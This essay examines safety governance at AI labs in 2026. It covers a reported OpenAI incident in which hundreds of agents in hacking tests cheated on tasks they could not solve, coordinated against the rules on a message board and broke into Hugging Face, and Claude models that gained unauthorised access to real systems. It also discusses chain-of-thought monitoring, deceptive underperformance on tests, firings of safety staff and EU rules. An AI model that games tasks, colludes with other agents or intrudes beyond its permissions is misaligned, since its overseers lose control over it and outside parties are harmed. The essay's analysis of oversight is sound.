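METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents in detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack.

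The investigation provides much less evidence about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the alert on 19 July. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July fell within that period, but none of the seven questions the investigators agreed with OpenAI concerned those decisions. The questions included which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned. The subjects both sides agreed to leave out include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation, according to Redwood Research.

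The investigators talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request data, but could not search the company's systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except in the cases it points out. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

METR also acknowledged that its investigators knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

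OpenAI became more open as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice and gave them fuller data after they pointed out gaps. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that critics still thought METR had too little time and access.

The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job, so their work cannot confirm OpenAI's account of who knew about the warning signs. Confirming it would require investigators with the power to choose the dates and question the managers, as the commission on the Challenger accident could.

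### Pressure to ship and OpenAI's new rules

Some OpenAI employees told Wired that pressure to ship products was one of the causes. The tests resumed two days after responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, which fits that claim. However, the agents behind most of the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch depended directly on that model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part.

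OpenAI gives other causes. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and agents stuck on those tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. The tests also ran without many of the safeguards the company uses in its products.

One of those safeguards could have been missing because of haste. OpenAI had systems that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flagged signs of bad behaviour. These systems covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests. OpenAI has not said whether it left the tests unmonitored to save time or money, or because nobody thought they needed monitoring.

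The company's two accounts differ slightly on how much it got wrong. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have".

The clearer rules OpenAI promised on stopping and restarting work are part of a wider protocol, which will also define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can isolate systems or notify outsiders. If such rules had existed on 7 July, someone in a known role would at least have had to approve the restart. But OpenAI's published plan does not assign these powers to particular posts.

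A second change may have a larger effect. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The test on 27 June continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have to show that it was safe to continue. Before the Challenger launch and during the Starliner programme, by contrast, the burden of proof fell on people who had doubts.

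The rule applies only to alerts classed as severe, though, and in August OpenAI was still defining its severity levels. A network scan during a hacking test might not have been classed as severe.

OpenAI also raised its requirements for alignment:

- Monitoring of the chain of thought became compulsory for all training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Alignment tests will cover models that the company uses only internally, such as the prototype.
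- Thresholds during training will determine whether staff contain a problem at once, correct it during the run or fix it before the next one.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

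The new requirements give alignment researchers more influence over how OpenAI trains its models, and the company was willing to delay training to meet them. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### The October dismissals

About five weeks after the reports came out, the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Balesni had also worked on it, and Wang was a programme manager. A week later, the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. The letter described three rather different cases.

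Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that developers could continue to monitor it. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

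Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and said she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The letter says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking information to the press about a supposedly harder-to-monitor design for OpenAI's next model.

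OpenAI rejected their version. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. It has not published its findings.

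The two sides may be describing different rules. A company can have a clear general policy on confidential information and still be unsure what an employee may tell an outside investigator during an emergency. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to be strict. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Nolan, at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which its own agents had just shown to be vulnerable.

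The claim about managers should be the easiest to check, because Balesni's exchanges with his superiors probably left a written record. If a manager approved what he shared, that manager should answer for it too. But the letter says only that he understood senior people to support the work. An executive can support an effort to agree on common standards without approving every document an employee sends to another company. The letter does not claim that a manager had approved Korbak's messages to METR, and Wang's case does not involve outside safety groups.

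The law would probably not have protected the dismissed researchers as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at LawAI, wrote on social media that California law protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who give information to private groups or the press. Nolan also quotes him as saying that this did not make the dismissals right.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. It did not end that work, and in November it invited METR and three other organisations to place assessors inside the company. Their other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to speak, is harder to check, because an employee who decides not to send METR a worrying result leaves no trace. The three had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would help whichever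 side is right about the dismissals.

### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, two days after the first report of the dismissals, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at the company and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches.

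Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a system and improving its safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays these passages from TechCrunch, which reported no connection between his departure and the three dismissals. He also wrote that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted labs to operate with the rigour of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

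Robinson's essay supports the employees who blamed pressure to ship. He had seen many launches from the inside and, unlike the three dismissed employees, was not answering an accusation. But the essay is one person's judgement of a culture, and preparing a safety report for a launch is very different from working on the on-call desk that handled the alert of 27 June.

Robinson's argument also raises a doubt about OpenAI's reforms, which are mostly new rules and monitoring, because he thinks the problem is the culture and not a missing rule. The events of 27 June give him some support. The staff on call had found the message board and could have recommended stopping, and more cautious colleagues might have done so without a written rule. But a rule that makes stopping the default would help a cautious employee who is reluctant to hold up everyone else's work.

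### How much split leadership explains

OpenAI's merger of safety with research did not cause the missed signals. It became public on 10 July, after the signs in May, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July. Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams in March, early enough to have contributed, but no published evidence connects that decision to the incident.

The division of work between Pachocki and Chen is not a good explanation either. OpenAI did not say in either account that the chief scientist or the chief research officer heard about the message board before 19 July, or that the two disagreed about the tests. If they did not know about the board, their division of duties made no difference.

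The important gap was lower down, between the people who noticed how the agents were behaving and the leaders who handled security incidents. It had a similar effect to split leadership, though not in the strict sense, because it did not separate a team's scientific head from its manager. Some employees had evidence that agents were cooperating against the rules, while those deciding whether the tests should continue saw only a compromised piece of software. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that handling it may take specialists from several teams.

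Putting one executive over all those teams would not have solved this by itself, since an executive can act only on what others report. An independent technical authority with a veto might have refused the restart, but it too would have needed to know about the message board.

Most of the technical failure had little to do with leadership. Many agents shared credentials, the software had previously unknown flaws, and the monitors were not running on the hacking tests. Stopping the test on 27 June could have prevented this break-in, but the flaws and the habits the models had learned in training would have remained. Haste may explain why the tests restarted so soon, although OpenAI's accounts do not describe what anyone said when approving the restart.

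Individual mistakes are harder to judge, and it would be unfair to call the on-call staff negligent without knowing what information they had or who received their advice. The three people who lost their jobs in October were not accused of missing the warning signs. Nolan reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for its agents' attacks, but the company has not publicly named anyone accountable for the decisions of 27 June or 7 July.

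Divided authority may explain part of the dispute over the dismissals, though nobody has shown that it does. The letter quotes Pachocki's public warning that the ability to monitor models' reasoning is "fragile", and his wish to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Balesni's work served that aim. A researcher who hears this from the chief scientist has good reason to think the work is important, but still doesn't know which documents they may share outside the company. If a different leader enforces the confidentiality rules, the researcher can break them while doing work the chief scientist encourages. Written approval from a named manager before anything was shared would have protected both Balesni and OpenAI.

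## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: safety leaders who also shape model development

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both give senior safety staff a role in developing their models. In 2024, Anthropic made its chief science officer responsible for carrying out its policy on catastrophic risk. The same year, Google DeepMind put one person in charge of both long-term alignment research and the safety of Gemini, its main family of models. Leaders in these roles can correct a model early in its training, but they also have to judge work that they or their staff produced.

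### Who leads safety at Anthropic

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic later that month to lead a new alignment team. TechCrunch reported at the time that he would answer to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer. Anthropic's job adverts show that one alignment team paired a research lead with a people manager, but they don't show whether Leike manages his researchers himself or works with a people manager too.

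Anthropic's alignment researchers both train and test Claude, the company's family of models. According to the team's web page, *Alignment*, they build the methods and data that teach Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, then check whether it behaves that way in a wide range of situations.

Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the risk policy. AI Productivity reports that Kaplan took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, when Anthropic revised the policy in 2024. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists the officer's duties but does not name the officer, so it does not confirm that Kaplan still holds the post. He was still chief science officer in 2026.

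The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, interprets the policy where its meaning is unclear, and makes sure the work it requires has enough resources. Staff can report breaches to the officer, but they must also be able to report them to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. That rule suggests a senior post with other executives under it, not a separate compliance job.

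Anthropic's main decisions about risk follow these steps:

1. Every three to six months, the company's specialists write a report on the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them.
2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or deploy.
4. They send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its board.

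The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies already create. In other cases they learn of the decision afterwards. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Three equal leaders at LIGO deadlocked without such a rule, but a chief executive can usually overrule a subordinate, which would weaken the officer's veto.

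### One person as chief scientist and risk officer

Suppose Kaplan still holds both posts, and tests shortly before a launch suggest that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes. As chief science officer, he would know how his staff had trained the model, how far to trust the tests and how long retraining would take. NASA lacked that kind of knowledge about Starliner when it had to certify the spacecraft. Kaplan could also probably order the retraining himself, while a separate compliance officer would have to ask for it.

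But he would also have spent months on the model, and refusing to approve it would delay any research that depended on it. Thiokol's head of engineering was in a similar position before the Challenger launch.

A scientist who already directs research also has influence that a compliance officer would take years to build, and an alignment team could benefit from that influence if its head reports to the same executive. However, the officer has to provide resources only for work that the risk policy requires. The hypothetical team that wants six weeks of compute would have to show that the policy requires its study, or compete with other teams for machines.

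Anthropic has some protection against a conflict of interest. If an employee accuses the officer of breaking the policy, at least one board member must receive the complaint. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted risk report. These measures would make it hard to hide a breach, but they do less to guard against an honest judgement that is too optimistic. To address that risk, Anthropic could ask a second scientist who had no part in building the model to approve the assessment too.

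### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that promise. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026).

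Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what all AI companies do. If one company stopped while the others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer study the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The company kept two narrower promises to delay, both of which apply only to models that could take over AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

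| State of the race | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has the lead |
| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" doing so |

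Product pressure would be strongest in the last case. Under the old policy, a safety leader could point to a missing safeguard and a written promise to stop. Under the new one, the same person may have to argue about what rival companies are doing, often with poor information, and commercial colleagues may know just as much about that.

Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company could leave the world no safer. But a promise to pause also gives more influence to people inside the company who want to wait, whatever competitors do. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Those people may trust Anthropic's next promise less.

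The Responsible Scaling Officer also helps write the rules that the officer is responsible for enforcing. The officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, which increased oversight in some ways and reduced it in others. Since April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. In July Anthropic reduced the group guaranteed to see the full report from all staff with regular security clearance to at least 200 people.

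In the February rewrite, Anthropic also created a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it intends to grade itself on. The company hopes this will force progress on work that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A roadmap sets dates for at least some safety work, whereas the hypothetical lab had a date for its launch but none for its alignment study.

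One goal was for Anthropic to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons than all the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, and had been moderately confident of succeeding when it set the goal. A study of how a model behaves when it believes nobody is checking would be harder to include in such a roadmap, because researchers cannot promise an answer by a given month.

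Anthropic's safety staff were close to development but did not remove every known flaw. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in the safety documents for earlier models. Researchers can know about a flaw long before they know how to train it away, so these problems may have persisted more because of gaps in the science than because of leadership.

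### The training delay and the 14-day wait

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow down. He said AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He also worried that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He wanted every company to act as if that incident had been its own.

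Amodei thought that extra time had also become more useful. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or scheme in ways worth studying, while researchers can learn a great deal about how alignment fails by studying current ones. If he is right, a delay helps most at a lab whose alignment researchers have the staff and computing power to use it.

On 30 November Amodei announced several steps, including that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay's main aims were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had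 prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

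In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposed a halt. He wrote that it was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large and he believes companies can build it safely. He acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a leading company has more power to pull its competitors towards safer practices but also speeds up the field by staying ahead.

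The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these steps would gain. Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence would arrive.

| Step | Estimated effect | Estimate by |
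|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |

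The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic continued its other research, and ideas developed during the delay can go into the model when training starts. Meanwhile, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is a little too low. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so they do not confirm each other, and its authors describe their results as highly uncertain.

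Critics wanted Anthropic to slow down far more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The AI Futures Project favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown.

These estimates measure the time until dangerous systems arrive. The effect on Anthropic's own safety research depends more on how its staff use that time. Six weeks of work before pretraining, with 100 more engineers, could improve the next model considerably even if the date of superintelligence hardly changed.

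The 14-day wait may be the more interesting change for an alignment team. It covers only research meant to make models more capable, so safety researchers could use the new model from the first day without having to persuade anyone. But someone has to decide which projects count as safety research, and at Anthropic the line between the two is unclear because the alignment team also helps train the product. A better way to make Claude follow instructions could improve both its safety and its abilities.

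An outsider cannot easily tell how real the delay is. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have used its machines for later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a false claim made so publicly. The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seemed, because OpenAI announced the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, as Deutscher reports.

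Amodei wrote that "we" had decided on the delay, so it is unclear whether the idea came from him, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the researchers who would have had to align the model. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July policy as current on 2 December, and that version contains no 14-day wait. The chief executive can therefore end the experiment without board approval, which a policy change would require. Amodei has said he hopes to formalise these steps over time.

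### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November, twelve days before Amodei's essay, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web described it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company had dropped in February. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

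The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Few of them could have seen how the company makes decisions, so their signatures are not evidence about that. But the two facts behind the complaint are public, and Amodei largely accepts the first, since he has written that being ahead accelerates the field. He and the signers disagree over whether Anthropic's influence on its competitors justifies that acceleration.

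The statement appeared at about the time of Anthropic's stock market debut. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public company worth $1 trillion that was losing allies who had helped to create it. Public shareholders could add to the product pressure on its safety leaders. Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after the listing, which suggests that the company can still accept a commercial cost. Nobody has shown whether the criticism affected the timing.

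### Google DeepMind's leader for two kinds of safety

Google created Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging its two main AI laboratories. Google DeepMind does long-term research and builds Gemini. It described its safety leadership in some detail in 2024 and 2025, but people may have changed posts since then.

Anca Dragan, a computer scientist from the University of California, Berkeley, became Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment in early 2024. She oversaw the AGI Safety and Alignment team, which studied the most serious risks from future systems, and the Gemini Safety team, which trained current models to behave safely. Rohin Shah helped lead the AGI Safety and Alignment team. Its executive sponsor was Shane Legg, a co-founder of the original DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, which gave the team an ally at the top of the company.

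Unlike a single head of research and safety, Dragan led safety work but not the development of more capable models. If a Gemini launch needed testers from the long-term team, she could weigh the two kinds of safety work against each other, because she understood both. She could refuse to lend the researchers, or lend them for two weeks instead of six. But if both teams were short of compute, she would have to ask for more from executives who were also responsible for Gemini's success.

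Sharing a leader can also help long-term researchers get their methods into the product, because a method that works in Shah's team has a short route to the people who train Gemini. The risk is that Gemini's deadlines crowd out the long-term work. Keeping a separate team with its own leaders, as Google DeepMind did, gives someone the job of objecting when that happens.

Google DeepMind also had two safety councils. Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which studied the risks of very capable systems and recommended safeguards. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed research, projects and partnerships against Google's published AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director of responsibility, chaired it in 2025.

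The councils had a role in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's risk policy. The February 2025 version required staff to write a response plan when tests showed that a model might be close to a dangerous ability. One or both of the councils, or a compliance council elsewhere in Google, would then review and approve the plan. A council is harder to pressure than one person, and its members can know about different kinds of risk. But the framework did not specify which body would decide in a particular case, so it would be difficult to tell afterwards who had approved a model that caused harm.

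Legg's roles overlapped much as Kaplan's did. He sponsored the alignment team, helped set the company's scientific direction and led a council that could review its models. But he shared the review work with other executives, whereas Anthropic's officer shares the final decision only with the chief executive.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this meant that people outside Google were using the model before they could read the results of its safety tests. Google released an experimental version to the public in March 2025 and published the model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety commitment, which the company denied. The delay does not show that Google skipped the tests.

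### Why the interpretability team changed its main tool

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, part of AGI Safety and Alignment, announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders. These tools are meant to find concepts inside a model. If the superposition hypothesis is correct, concepts overlap in a neural network, so studying its units one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder takes a snapshot of the network's activity, *x*, and rebuilds it as *x̂* by combining a few items from a long list of "features". Researchers train it to make this total as small as possible:

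‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of features in use)

The first part is the error in the copy. The second penalises using many features, and *λ* sets how heavy that penalty is. Researchers hope each feature will match something people can recognise, such as a request for help with a crime.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the features, so the team tested whether the features were useful for detecting harmful intent in messages to a chatbot. The test included types of message that were not among the training examples. The team compared the features with a linear probe, which multiplies each part of the network's activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and treats a high total as a warning.

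The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar messages. A detector based on a single feature could not even fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features worked well on familiar messages but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, which matter more for safety because attackers keep changing their wording. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the rebuilt snapshot, *x̂*, than on the original, which suggests the autoencoder discarded information the probe needed.

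The test covered only one kind of task. A probe also works only if researchers already know what they want to find and have examples of it, while an autoencoder might reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. The team found the tools helpful for spotting faults in datasets and kept them for such purposes. But it cited similar results from other researchers and concluded that the field had probably invested too much in the method.

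Neel Nanda, who led the team, and Shah were among the announcement's signatories. They presented the change as the team's own decision, based largely on its own experiments, and did not mention any instruction from executives. The researchers had a lot to lose by the change, because the year before they had released a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, which had taken a great deal of compute to train.

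Teams often struggle to give up a method after such an investment, as LIGO did with its gas laser. Google DeepMind's team changed course quickly, perhaps because the people who saw the results also chose the research questions. A manager who had promised executives more autoencoders might have been slower to accept the evidence.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a different choice. The day after the announcement, it published research that used a related tool to trace the steps a Claude model took to reach its answers. Both teams knew the arguments for and against these methods, so they probably differed in scientific judgement. Researchers outside the two labs also benefited from being able to compare both approaches, which they could not have done if one chief scientist had set the agenda for everyone.

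A demand for useful results can still shift long-term research towards products. Gemini needs to recognise harmful requests now, and in early 2026 some of the same researchers published work on probes designed for Gemini. This work benefits safety, but a tool for discovering a future model's hidden aims might fail every practical test for years and still be worth building. The team's announcement does not indicate that Dragan or the Gemini developers influenced the choice of test, though a leader responsible for both kinds of work would have seen the benefits of the practical work first.

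### The five powers at the two labs

The table combines Anthropic's 2026 policy and earlier reports about its staff with Google DeepMind's descriptions of itself from 2024 and 2025.

| Power | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Leike and other research leads; public roadmap goals for some safety work | Team leaders such as Nanda and Shah, within Dragan's organisation |
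| Allocating people and compute | Executives; the Responsible Scaling Officer must make sure that policy work has enough | Dragan between her own teams; probably executives for compute |
| Setting pay and promotion | Not public | Not public |
| Stopping work or a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust in some cases | Councils review plans for dangerous abilities; the person with the final say is not public |
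| Answering for the outcome | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Divided among councils and executives |

Responsibility is easier to trace at Anthropic, where two officials must approve each risk report. Google DeepMind's review involves more people, so it should depend less on one scientist's judgement, but there is no obvious person to question. Google DeepMind provides better evidence of how research is chosen, because its interpretability team published both its decision and the experiments behind it.

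The two companies have published much less about what happens when leaders disagree. An outsider would want to know how often Anthropic's officer has refused a model, whether the chief executive accepted the refusal, and whether a council at Google DeepMind has ever delayed Gemini. It would also help to know how many requests for compute each lab's alignment researchers made and how many the lab granted. A lab could publish these totals without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

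Companies also choose what to publish about their work. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is largely a self-assessment, with a closing commentary from the Trust. Daniela Amodei, another co-founder, writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Evaluators with access to staff and records could check some of the report's claims.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. The interpretability team had published its negative results days earlier. Those results were awkward for the team, but they gave competitors little advantage and did not make Gemini look bad, so their publication doesn't reliably show how the company would treat a study that helped competitors or made Gemini look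 bad.

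## Rules that require labs to say who is responsible

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how much to disclose about who can stop a model and who is responsible for it. Since 2025, governments have begun to limit that choice. The European Union has gone furthest, with a code that advises against having one executive both run research and monitor its risks. Three US states have passed laws that rely mainly on disclosure, and the White House has obtained voluntary promises from six companies.

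### The EU's four responsibilities

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. These companies must assess and reduce the risks. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission (2025), gives more detail on who inside a company should manage these risks and describes four responsibilities.

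| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping to manage risk, checking how well it is done and carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
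| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The Code gives ownership of a risk to the people whose work creates it, much as OpenAI did when it merged safety with research. But under the Code, the executive who monitors the process "must not also be responsible" for activities such as research and product development. NASA separates its technical authorities from its project managers for much the same reason.

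The Code requires clear responsibilities but lets a company distribute them in a way that suits its structure, so this separation is not strictly compulsory. A company that follows the arrangement in the table is presumed to have done enough, while a company that chooses a different one must justify it. Small and medium-sized companies get simpler rules, which don't require the monitoring executive to stay out of research.

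### A lab with one head of research and safety

Suppose a lab's head of safety reports to the research chief, who runs model development. Shortly before a launch, testers find that the new model sometimes hides its mistakes.

The research chief can own this risk under the Code. The same person may decide to retrain the model, and would be accountable for that decision if the problem reached users. One executive could also own the risks from both research and products.

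An executive other than the research chief should monitor how the lab handles the problem. This could be the chief risk officer, or perhaps the head of legal affairs, who could tell the board if the research chief was playing down the test results. A third person should provide assurance. The Code doesn't expressly forbid one executive from both carrying out the risk assessments and telling the board they are adequate, but that executive would be judging their own work.

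The lab might instead promote its head of safety to the executive team and make that person the monitor. If the head of safety ran no research, this would seem to satisfy the Code's wording, even if the research chief still set their pay. The Code bars the monitor from running research but doesn't specify whom the monitor should report to. A regulator could still object, because the Code lists "sufficient independence" for risk staff among the signs of a healthy risk culture.

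OpenAI has signed the Code, but its current structure doesn't make clear who monitors risk. Mark Chen fits the role of risk owner. Mia Glaese would be an awkward choice as monitor because her title covers both research and safety. Saachi Jain prepares the risk assessments, but she reports to Glaese, and accounts of the July reorganisation don't list her among the company's top executives. OpenAI may have given the monitoring job to someone outside research. Anthropic would also need someone else as monitor if its chief science officer is still its Responsible Scaling Officer.

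### Resources, risk culture and incident reports

The Code also requires senior management and the board to oversee the staff, money, information, computing power and other resources given to the people responsible for risk. This is more relevant to the dispute over Superalignment than most rules are, but the Code requires only that these resources be "appropriate" and gives no figure.

The hypothetical alignment team that wants six weeks of compute could try to use this provision. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, which is close to what the team wants to study. The team could argue that the lab's risk assessments are unreliable without the study. But the lab could reply that its usual launch tests are good enough, and the Code would not settle the disagreement.

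The Code gives examples of a healthy company culture. In such a company, staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, managers act on internal reports, and incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. The company also doesn't retaliate against people who take well-founded information about these risks to the authorities, but that wouldn't clearly protect an employee who shared information with a private evaluator such as METR. The experts who led the drafting saw a wider gap in whistleblower protection and urged the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, to set up its own channel for anonymous reports.

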